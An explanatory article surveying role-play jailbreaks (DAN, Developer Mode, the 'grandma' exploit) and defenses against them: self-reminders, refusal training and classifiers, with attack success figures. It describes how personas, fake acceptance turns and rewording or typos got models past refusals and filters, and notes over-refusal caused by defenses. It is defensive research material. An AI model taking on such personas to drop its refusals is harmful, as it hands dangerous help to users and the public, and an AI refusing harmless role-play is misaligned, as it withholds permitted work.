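# Defenses against role-play jailbreaks: self-reminders, refusal training and input and output classifiers

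## How role-play jailbreaks work and how defenses are scored

A role-play jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it would normally refuse, by assigning the model a character or setting the request inside a fiction. Such prompts appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Developers and researchers have since tried three main defenses: wrapping the user's request in a short safety reminder, training the model to refuse collected jailbreak prompts, and running separate programs that screen requests and replies.

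### Safety training and the system prompt

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, enables it to continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer as a helpful assistant. This later training includes safety training, in which people or other models grade the model's replies to harmful requests, and the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) are adjusted to make refusals more likely. Safety training does not reliably erase what the model learned in pretraining, so a jailbreak can still bring it out.

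The company that runs a chatbot can also supply a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to the whole conversation. It may be as short as a sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant. The system prompt is text that the model processes along with the user's messages, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

### Personas and fictional frames

The best-known persona is DAN, short for "do anything now". A 22-year-old student posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). It told ChatGPT to pretend to be an AI that had broken free of its usual rules. Within days some users found that it no longer worked, so others posted reworded versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 added a game in which the model lost points whenever it dropped the character, and threatened that it would cease to exist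 at zero.

Developer Mode prompts claim that the model is running in a special mode with the content rules off. They also tend to be long. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, sorted 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sources into groups with similar wording. The Developer Mode group averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt, against 426 for the original DAN and its close variants.

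A fictional frame changes what a request appears to be without changing the rules. In the "grandma" story, which the games site Kotaku described, a user asked Discord's chatbot Clyde to speak as a dead grandmother, a former chemical engineer who used to talk at bedtime about her work making napalm. An OECD incident record, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), lists methamphetamine and malware among the other things users got Clyde to explain.

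The two forms overlap, since the grandmother is also a character. But DAN is defined as having no rules, so once the model is speaking as DAN, the user can ask the harmful question outright. The grandmother isn't defined that way, and the model gives the dangerous material as part of her story. The difference matters to defenders because people copy persona prompts as long blocks of text, which a developer can collect, whereas anyone can make up a new story.

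Researchers define role-play differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) has a family of "Impersonation Attacks & Fictional Scenarios" that includes playing a role, presenting a request as something innocent such as academic research, and placing it in a story or joke. It classifies developer modes as privilege escalation and DAN as a mixture of fiction and conflicting goals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts Developer Mode as role-play because the prompt also gives the model a personality.

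Role-play is a popular approach. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and the students used the impersonation family of techniques in 696 of the 1,364 conversations, more than any other family. Impersonation succeeded in 15.1% of those conversations, compared with 6.4% when students asked without using any technique. These figures are a better guide to popularity than to strength, because most conversations combined several techniques and some of the tasks, such as extracting a secret word, had little to do with getting harmful help.

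### Why a character weakens a refusal

The usual explanation is what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are compatible on most inputs, but a jailbreak sets them against each other, so that refusing means breaking an instruction or producing unlikely text. With DAN, refusing means both. A refusal would break the prompt's detailed rules for playing the character. The prompt also has the model begin each answer with the character's name, which makes a refusal in the assistant's usual voice an unlikely continuation.

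Wei and colleagues tested the idea on simpler prompts, using 32 harmful requests based on material from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When they told GPT-4 to open its reply with a sentence of gleeful agreement, it gave harmful answers to seven of the requests (22%). When they told it to open with a plain greeting, it gave harmful answers to two (6%). The test is small, but it suggests that the content of the opening matters, not just the presence of an extra instruction. They also note that the published training method behind GPT-4's predecessors explicitly penalizes drifting too far from the pretrained model. If so, the trade-off is part of the training objective, and a larger model would not remove it.

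Wei and colleagues also propose a second cause, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a type of prompt that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both ideas, but neither is settled. Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of the commercial models they tested, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis about failures that remain poorly understood.

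Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied what happens inside models when they play roles. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes while it produces text. They averaged the activations for the roles and for the model's ordinary assistant behavior, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end of this direction made it more likely to take on other characters completely. Keeping its activations within their normal range made it more resistant to persona jailbreaks. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. This fits well enough with competing objectives. On that account, the instructions in the prompt push the model's activations away from the assistant end.

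### Where the three defenses act

A self-reminder is a safety instruction placed in the prompt before and after the user's request, telling the model to answer responsibly. In Wei and colleagues' terms, it adds an instruction that favors refusal. It needs no retraining, but the model still receives the jailbreak along with the reminder.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. Developers train the model further on examples that pair a harmful request, often inside a jailbreak prompt, with a safe reply. The change applies to every conversation, including harmless ones.

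A safety classifier is a separate program, usually also a model, that labels a request or a reply safe or unsafe. The classifier isn't asked to play a character, so it can block a reply even after the main model has taken on a persona. But it still has to recognize harmful content when it is presented as fiction. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides defenses in much the same way, into prompt-level defenses, changes to the model, and checks on its output.

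### Attack success rate and repeated tries

The standard score for all of these is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful replies ÷ attempts

Scoring a defense requires deciding which replies are harmful. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply answered the question, so a general description of a botnet, without steps for building one, counted as a failed attack. Many studies use another model as the judge, and its mistakes can distort comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that each give harmful replies to exactly half of all attacks. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still report attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it mostly errs by missing harm in the first system's replies and by seeing harm that is not there in the second's.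 A defense that changes how a model words its refusals could gain or lose points in the same way.

The number of tries matters even more. Take an invented defense that lets 20% of attempts through. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts fails every time with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and so succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, about 89%. In general the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k tries that each succeed with probability p. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much this can do without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, on a setting that makes replies vary a great deal, and 83% of the requests drew at least one reply that counted as a success. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% for single tries. (Many of the requests were fairly innocent, which inflates both figures.)

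Real tries are not independent, so the 89% is not a forecast. Some requests get through easily and others almost never do, so after one failure, the next attempt will probably fail too. Suppose that a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The success rate is then 20% after one try at every request and still 20% after ten. Real data lie between these extremes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analyzed repeated attacks with 159 harmful requests on several leading models. For each request, the formula held, and the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially. The average success rate over all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests rarely succeeded.

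Attempts can also be copies of one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, which comes close to counting one attempt a hundred times. Attempts can also build on earlier ones, which helps the attacker, since a person who sees why one prompt failed can write a better one.

An average success rate over many prompts can understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the most effective one. Wei and colleagues tried four popular role-play prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site on GPT-4. A persona called AIM succeeded on 75% of the requests, two versions of Developer Mode on 53% and 50%, and Evil Confidant, which had the site's top effectiveness score, on none. The average was about 45%. Across the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5, the mean success rate was 68.5% and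 the best prompt reached 99.8%.

### Static tests, adaptive attacks and over-refusal

Most of these figures come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attack prompts written without knowledge of the defense. Xie and colleagues, for example, tested the self-reminder on 58 such prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the prompt in response to the defense, as the Reddit users did when DAN stopped working.

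Defenses that stop nearly every attack in their original tests can fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search and human testers, and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort a break took, so the results don't show how often these defenses would fail against ordinary users.

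Static tests have some value because they measure how well a defense stops people who paste in a known prompt. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, which suggests that they were more often amateurs than specialists. But a low attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence that a defense will stop anyone willing to rewrite the prompt.

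A defense can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of harmless requests, must be measured separately. This problem is acute for role-play because most role-play is harmless. Only 9.3% of the 15,140 prompts that Shen and colleagues gathered were jailbreaks, even though some of their sources were forums devoted to jailbreaking. Most of the jailbreak prompts were also close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games, characters and stories, which makes them hard to identify by topic.

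A model that resists role-play jailbreaks may also fail harmless requests, as Claude v1.3 did. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. Three of their four role-play prompts never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. But under two of the four prompts, it also failed a harmless control question whose answer was "unicorn".

When jailbreaks are rare, a defense with a low error rate can still block more harmless conversations than attacks. If 100 of 10,000 role-play conversations are jailbreaks, a defense that stops 90% of the jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 2% of everything else would stop 90 attacks and 198 harmless conversations. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, therefore score defenses on over-refusal, usefulness and delay as well as attack success. They also argue for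 counting only what a defense adds to the model's own refusals. If a model refuses 95 of 100 attacks unaided, a defense that brings the total to 97 is credited with stopping two.

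## Self-reminders added around the user's request

A self-reminder is the easiest of the three defenses to implement, since the operator of a chatbot only has to add a few sentences to each request. Xie, Yi and colleagues proposed the method in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023) and tested it on four models.

### The wording and the idea behind it

The passage before the user's message begins, "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" A request to answer the user's query responsibly follows. The passage after the message starts with "Remember" and repeats the warning.

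Xie and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology, where self-reminders are mental or external cues that people use to help them stick to a task or control their behavior. The analogy is loose because people set these cues for themselves, while the operator writes the model's reminder and the model receives it as more text.

They also hypothesized that if a user's prompt can set a mode, as Developer Mode prompts try to do, the operator's text should be able to set one too. A reminder around the whole message would work against a persona by setting an outer mode, that of a responsible assistant, with the persona as only an instruction inside it. The defense would then rely on the same tendency to follow instructions that jailbreaks exploit.

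### The original test

Xie and colleagues started with 76 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks. They dropped two that needed manual editing for each task and 16 that succeeded 20% of the time or less on ChatGPT. Of the 58 that remained, 57 gave the model a persona exempt from the usual rules, and 16 added a fictional scenario. The results therefore apply mainly to persona prompts and less to requests hidden in a story.

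The researchers combined each prompt with ten harmful instructions. Five asked for misinformation, and five for what they called toxic content, such as a phishing email or a blackmail letter. That made 580 attacks, which they ran five times on each model.

The researchers scored the replies with two automated checks and read them themselves when the checks disagreed, which happened about a tenth of the time. One check was a ChatGPT-based classifier. The other asked the model to begin its answer with a marker word, whose appearance would indicate a successful attack. That request could weaken refusals, as the forced openings tested by Wei and colleagues did. But the study's *Supplementary Information* reports that the marker had only a small effect on a sample of attacks. It raised the success rate from 65.74% to 68.89% without the reminder and lowered it from 22.04% to 19.63% with the reminder.

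The reminder lowered the average attack success rate on all four models:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 77% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 65% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 20% |

ChatGPT's starting rate is high partly because Xie and colleagues chose prompts that already worked on it. The averages also combine two kinds of instruction with very different results. Nearly all of GPT-4's improvement came from the misinformation attacks, where the reminder cut its rate of harmful replies from about 38% to 9%. On the toxic instructions, the rate started at only 2% and fell to zero.

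Some jailbreak prompts were much harder to stop than others. These gave very detailed instructions for a particular kind of output, or banned text that a defended model tends to produce, such as warnings and statements about being a responsible AI. An attacker could add either feature without knowing the reminder's wording.

### Why Vicuna gained so little

Vicuna's developers built it by further training Meta's Llama model, without much emphasis on safety. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder can only help a model recall values it has already learned. This makes sense because the reminder contains no list of harmful requests and no examples of refusals, so the model has to get those from its safety training.

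The closest comparison is between Llama-2 and Vicuna, which come from the same family and were both tested in versions with 13 billion weights. The reminder helped Llama-2, which had more safety training, far more than it helped Vicuna. The two models also differ in other ways, so this only suggests that safety training makes the reminder more effective.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), self-reminder prompting cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B was much more vulnerable than Llama-3.1-8B in the paper's wider attack tests (62.0% against 18.4%), yet the reminder reduced attack success by 40 percentage points on both. A model that is often jailbroken may still have learned enough about refusing for a reminder to help. The paper treats these defense results as provisional because the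 model that judged the replies has known defects.

### Placement, wording and the first adaptive attacks

Xie and colleagues also tried each half of the reminder alone. The passage before the request worked better than the one after it, and using both worked best. They suggest the opening passage is stronger because training prompts often begin by telling the model who it is. They interpret the added benefit of using both as support for the outer-mode hypothesis. But using both also states the warning twice, so the gain could come from repetition.

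The exact wording mattered less than having a reminder at all. Versions that warned or praised the model also worked, and praise did slightly better than the plain reminder. Xie and colleagues then had ChatGPT write five new reminders and GPT-4 repeatedly revise them based on the attacks that got through. They used a separate set of 37 jailbreak prompts and ten instructions for this, to avoid tuning the reminder to the test. The best revised version beat the handwritten one.

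They also wrote two adaptive attacks that added text telling ChatGPT to ignore any instructions outside the user's message. The reminder generally held up, although one attack did better than the other despite containing much the same instruction. This was a mild test because both prompts were fixed. It didn't measure what would happen if an attacker kept revising a prompt until it worked, as Nasr and colleagues later did with other defenses.

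A multistep attack on private data was more successful. Xie and colleagues tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from a public collection of messages from Enron, the collapsed energy company. For addresses at Enron's own domain, a single jailbreak prompt produced an address 62.6% of the time without the reminder and 21.0% with it. The multistep version added a made-up acceptance of the jailbreak to the conversation before asking for the address. It succeeded 93.2% of the time without the reminder and still 80.0% with it. (Many of the addresses were wrong. The multistep attack produced the correct one 56.0% of the time without the reminder and 46.4% with it.)

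Xie and colleagues suspect that the fake acceptance weakened the reminder. This would follow from the competing-objectives account, since a refusal is a less natural continuation once the model appears to have agreed.

### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly used self-reminders as a baseline for judging their own attacks or defenses. They don't all use the term to mean the same thing, so their scores may not be comparable.

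In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested the reminder's original wording on GPT-3.5 with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. Takemoto tried each question with 24 handwritten jailbreaks and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked. The reminder reduced the success rate from 51.3% to 35.9%, which removed nearly all the jailbreaks' advantage, since asking the questions repeatedly with the reminder but no jailbreak had about the same success rate. For automatically reworded requests, the reminder reduced the success rate only from 72.8% to 67.2%.

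OpenAI's updates had already weakened the handwritten jailbreak prompts. They succeeded on 77.2% of the questions with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which Xie and colleagues had used, and on 51.3% by November. That drop of about 26 points is larger than the further 15-point drop from adding the reminder.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) also kept the reminder's original text, including the name ChatGPT, although they were testing diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a reply at once and refine it over several passes. On one of these models, LLaDA-8B, the reminder lowered the average attack success rate across nine sets of harmful prompts from 63.29% to 28.41%.

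The average conceals very uneven protection:

- Success fell from 96.09% to 32.40% for an attack that sets up a persona over a long dialogue.
- It fell from 100% to 50.56% for requests placed inside a story, a table or a piece of code.
- It barely moved, from 97.14% to 94.86%, for an attack that Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, designed specifically for diffusion models.

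The first two results, which matter most for role-play, suggest that a reminder can still stop many persona attacks on a model very different from ChatGPT, but that it is less reliable when the harmful request is part of another task.

Mia and colleagues report a lower average success rate, 6.44%, for nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with a self-reminder. That rate also reflects the model's own refusals.

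Other papers have changed the method. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) uses a safety instruction in the system prompt as the reminder. This version did better than two other defenses but left a multi-turn attack largely effective. The "self-reminder" in Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is further from the original. The model analyzes its earlier replies, writes feedback on them and includes that feedback in later prompts, so the method's scores are not evidence about a fixed reminder.

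Hu and Hooi separately tested an ordinary safety prompt, which is closer to Xie and colleagues' reminder than the feedback method is. Against DeepInception, an attack built on nested fiction, the safety prompt reduced the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B only from 28.0% to 22.5%, while the feedback method reduced it to 14.1%. Treating 14.1% as a score for the reminder would overestimate how well a few fixed sentences work against fiction.

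### The cost to harmless requests

Xie and colleagues found that the reminder did little damage to ChatGPT's ordinary abilities. They compared its scores on 12 standard language tasks with and without the reminder, and ten changed by less than two points. The largest drop was on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 72.90% to 69.03%, perhaps because the reminder made the model more likely to choose the cautious "neutral" answer. The score for recognizing sentences with the same meaning rose from 79.88 to 82.64.

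These tasks, such as translation, summarizing news and comparing sentences, are a weak test of over-refusal. None involves playing a character or writing a story, where a defense against role-play jailbreaks would be most likely to interfere.

The reminder made replies preachier. Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT how to buy a gun in California. Without the reminder, its answer began with the safety certificate that buyers need. With the reminder, the answer began with a statement that ChatGPT had to promote responsible and ethical behavior, then gave much of the same information. A question about buying marijuana, which is legal in the state, had a similar result. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such statements are uninformative and could annoy users.

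Later tests found a more serious problem, that self-reminders can make models refuse more harmless questions. Both Mia and colleagues and Hazimeh and colleagues used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In Mia and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8% of these questions without a self-reminder and 22% with one. Hazimeh and colleagues saw refusals rise from 12.22% to 20.56% on LLaDA-8B, but not on another diffusion model, Dream-7B, which already refused 28.33% without a self-reminder.

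XSTest deliberately concentrates on borderline wording, so these rates would be much lower in everyday use. On mathematics problems, LLaDA-8B's refusals rose only from zero to 2.78%. But fiction about crime or violence is closer to XSTest than to mathematics, so an operator whose users write such stories can expect some of them to get extra refusals.

### Reminders in deployed products

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, still uses added text to control safety behavior in its products. Its June 2026 report on the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models said that some responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm were worse, and that parts of child safety had room for improvement. Anthropic said it had largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, and was working on them in training for future models.

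According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to the prompt in the company's apps don't apply to the API, the service other developers use to build on Claude. Those developers have to write their own safety instructions.

The published prompts contain much more specific rules than Xie and colleagues' reminder did. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under the newer prompt, Claude should not give guidance on making illegal drugs, but it may give information that could save a life. After refusing to reproduce song lyrics, it should also refuse reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The lyrics rule is about copyright, but people also adapt jailbreaks by rewording refused requests.

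These rules come at the start of a conversation, so they don't show that Anthropic wraps each message in a reminder. A personal blog, *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, notes that Claude's published prompts have long had an unchanged section called "anthropic_reminders". The name suggests that Anthropic may also use separate reminders, but it doesn't show where they appear or how well they work. Outsiders can't rule out other safety text, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, and that version is used in some chats with web search turned off.

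Developers may also need fewer fixed instructions as models improve. Anthropic cut 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company now tries to guide its Fable models through context instead of flat prohibitions. But that change concerned prompting in general, and the Fable 5.1 prompt for Claude's consumer apps still firmly prohibits some content involving drugs and copyrighted text.

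## Training models to refuse collected jailbreak prompts

A self-reminder can only draw on what a model has already learned about refusing. Refusal training aims to teach it more, using examples of jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. How well this works depends largely on whether the model learns to recognize the harmful request within a role-play or only the role-play itself.

### Building a training set

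Leading developers keep their safety training data private. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, published an open alternative called WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 prompts and replies. They built it in five steps:

1. They searched two large logs of real chatbot conversations for harmful exchanges and kept about 16,850 prompts that also drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. GPT-4 broke these prompts down into some 105,000 tactics, which came to 5,688 distinct kinds once the researchers had merged near-duplicates.
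2. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests. Two models then rewrote these as jailbreaks, using between two and seven randomly chosen tactics each time. After the researchers removed rewrites that had lost the harmful point, 82,728 remained.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each plain request, and the researchers reused that refusal for the jailbreak versions. The model therefore sees the same answer with and without the disguise.
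4. They added 50,050 plain questions that only sound dangerous and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, all with helpful answers. One of these tells the model that it is a separate system with no need to follow earlier rules, sets up an imaginary situation, and then asks why left-handed people might face bias at work.
5. They mixed 200,000 of these examples with 300,000 ordinary ones and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. For a prompt x and a target reply y, training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that reply.

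Jiang and colleagues also trained versions of the model on only part of the safety data. The DAN column below shows results on jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and the last column shows refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

| Safety data in training | Plain harmful requests: success | DAN collection: success | WildJailbreak test: success | Harmless lookalikes refused |
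|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |

Training on plain requests taught the model to refuse harmful ones, but most of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. Training only on harmful prompts stopped nearly all of those attacks, but the model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. An ordinary over-refusal test such as XSTest would not have revealed this, because its harmless questions have no jailbreak wording. The same model refused 10.0% of them, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds of prompts. A developer who wants to keep role-play working therefore has to test with harmless role-play.

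The model trained on the full set did much better on that set's own test (1.7%) than on the DAN collection (14.0%). Jiang and colleagues made the test prompts with the same method as the training prompts, so the lower figure partly measures how well the model learned that method's style.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a comparison model on Shen and colleagues' DAN data and two older safety datasets. Attack success on the DAN collection fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on the WildJailbreak test it only fell from 71.0% to 67.7%. The older datasets may partly explain the small drop on WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues suspect that many of the "safe" replies in them were poor examples, because raters had only judged them better than an alternative. Still, the result is consistent with refusal training helping mainly against the kinds of prompt that developers have collected.

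The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but Jiang and colleagues needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples, to raise a combined score for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones above 95%.

### What happened to the old prompts on ChatGPT

Shen and colleagues collected their jailbreak prompts between December 2022 and December 2023, a period in which OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. They ran their 55 test prompts, which came from the 11 largest families, on three versions of the model:

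| GPT-3.5 version | Average prompt | Best prompt | No jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 41.6% |

The last column is high because the test included topics such as legal and financial advice, which the model usually answered despite OpenAI's rules. The column also hardly changed, so the November model was no stricter about questions asked without a jailbreak. With that model, an average jailbreak worked far less often than simply asking.

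Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, inside the jailbreak prompts that had stopped working. The November model refused those as well, so the safeguard was reacting to the jailbreak prompts regardless of the questions they contained.

OpenAI had not disclosed what the safeguard was. Refusal training could produce this behavior, as the 54.4% figure for WildJailbreak's harmful-only model shows. A filter that checked prompts before they reached the model could also produce it.

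Rewording the jailbreak prompts weakened this safeguard, as would be expected if it was tied to their wording. Shen and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese and back, had a language model paraphrase them, and added random typos. The most effective prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 60.0% after translation, to as much as 71.4% after paraphrasing, and to 85.7% with typos in 10% of the words.

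The average prompt recovered less. Its success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, still well below March's 68.5%. So the safeguard still gave some protection against people who reworded a prompt without much thought. But beating a prompt's original score took fewer than ten rewordings on average, and none of the methods required any skill.

Developers can only train on, or filter for, the prompts they have found. Some less popular prompts also still worked. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from smaller families, and three still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November model. Two of the three came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts.

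### Training a model to ignore the persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, tried to teach a model the harm instead of the wrapper. They start from a condition that a safe model should meet. For any harmful request q and any persona p, the chance of a safe reply should be about the same with the persona as without it:

π(safe reply | p, q) ≈ π(safe reply | q)

Ordinary models are far from meeting this standard. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when asked directly, and to 93.6% under personas that an automated search had selected to elicit such replies.

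Their method, Persona-Invariant Alignment, uses that search to supply its training data. A program merges and rewrites persona descriptions over 40 generations, favoring those that draw the most harmful replies and those whose descendants do. Li and colleagues kept 100 varied personas that had each succeeded at least 60% of the time, and trained the model on a sum of three losses (quantities that training tries to make small):

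total loss = preference loss + 0.1 × harmless-data loss + persona loss

The preference loss uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful. Half of the 20,000 pairs include a persona. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the model before training. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(0.1 × [log(π(safe)/π₀(safe)) − log(π(harmful)/π₀(harmful))])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training makes the safe reply ten times as likely and the harmful one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to about 0.49. This formula is a standard method called direct preference optimization.

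The loss on harmless data is the same −log π(y | x) as in WildJailbreak's training. It covers 15,000 ordinary instructions and harmless questions that sound harmful. A larger model wrote the answers to a third of them in the voice of random personas, so that the model being trained wouldn't learn to treat every persona as a sign of harm.

The persona loss is the new part. It compares the model's output for a harmful request with and without the persona, and grows as the two move apart. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

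persona loss = Σ π(y | q) × log(π(y | q) / π(y | p, q)), summed over possible outputs y

Suppose, for example, that the model can only refuse or comply. If it refuses 98% of the time without the persona and 10% with it, the persona loss is about 2.16. If training raises the refusal rate with the persona to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.05. When calculating each adjustment, Li and colleagues treat the model's answer without the persona as fixed. Otherwise the model could also lower the loss by becoming as unsafe without the persona as it is with it. The design assumes that the model already refuses direct requests. Where it doesn't, the persona loss trains the model toward a harmful answer, and only the preference loss counteracts this.

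For the main test, Li and colleagues used personas developed from personality-type descriptions. The model had not seen these personas in training. They averaged attack success across seven sets of harmful prompts and over-refusal across five sets of harmless ones.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: over-refusal | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
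| Original model | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 12.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.2% | 19.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |
| Method without the persona loss | 9.9% | 11.4% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Full method | 5.4% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Most of the protection came from the other two losses. On Qwen, they reduced attack success to 9.9% without the persona loss, and adding it cut the remaining attack success by nearly half. The persona loss also slightly reduced over-refusal, which is encouraging because a defense that simply refused more often would have increased it.

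Whether the full method causes less over-refusal than plain fine-tuning depends on the model. On Qwen, plain fine-tuning more than tripled over-refusal, while the full method had a much smaller effect. Llama refused more harmless prompts after the full method than after plain fine-tuning. The averages don't support Li and colleagues' claim that their method avoids plain fine-tuning's heavy over-refusal on Llama too.

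The models' role-playing skill barely changed. On CharacterEval, a Chinese test of how well a model plays a character, Qwen's score for staying in character fell from 2.833 to 2.823 and its score for conversation from 3.645 to 3.631. Llama's scores fell slightly more. But none of the test's scores measure refusals, so they don't show whether the trained models would still write a convincing murderer.

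The training only partly protected against other disguises. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which combine many tactics, attack success on Qwen fell from 45.8% to 24.2%. The test personas were new, but they were a fixed set that the researchers developed against a different model, Qwen3-Max. An adaptive attacker would rerun the persona search on the trained model, which Li and colleagues don't report doing. Their two models are also small, so it is unclear how much of the result would hold for a leading commercial model.

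### Training against automated attackers

By early 2026, the leading models had become fairly good at refusing the kind of prompt that Shen and colleagues had collected. In January, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compared models from several companies under attack. Attacks that reused a fixed template often failed, while those in which an automated system spread a harmful goal over several turns succeeded much more often. According to the report's project page, GPT-5.2 had the highest worst-case safety score at 82%, while Doubao 1.8 scored 12% and Grok 4.1 Fast 4%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because these models differ in many ways, but it fits the pattern of defenses handling old prompts better than new ones.

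An alternative to relying on collected prompts is to generate new attacks continually. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained alongside a group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find different attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to produce training data for GPT-5.6.

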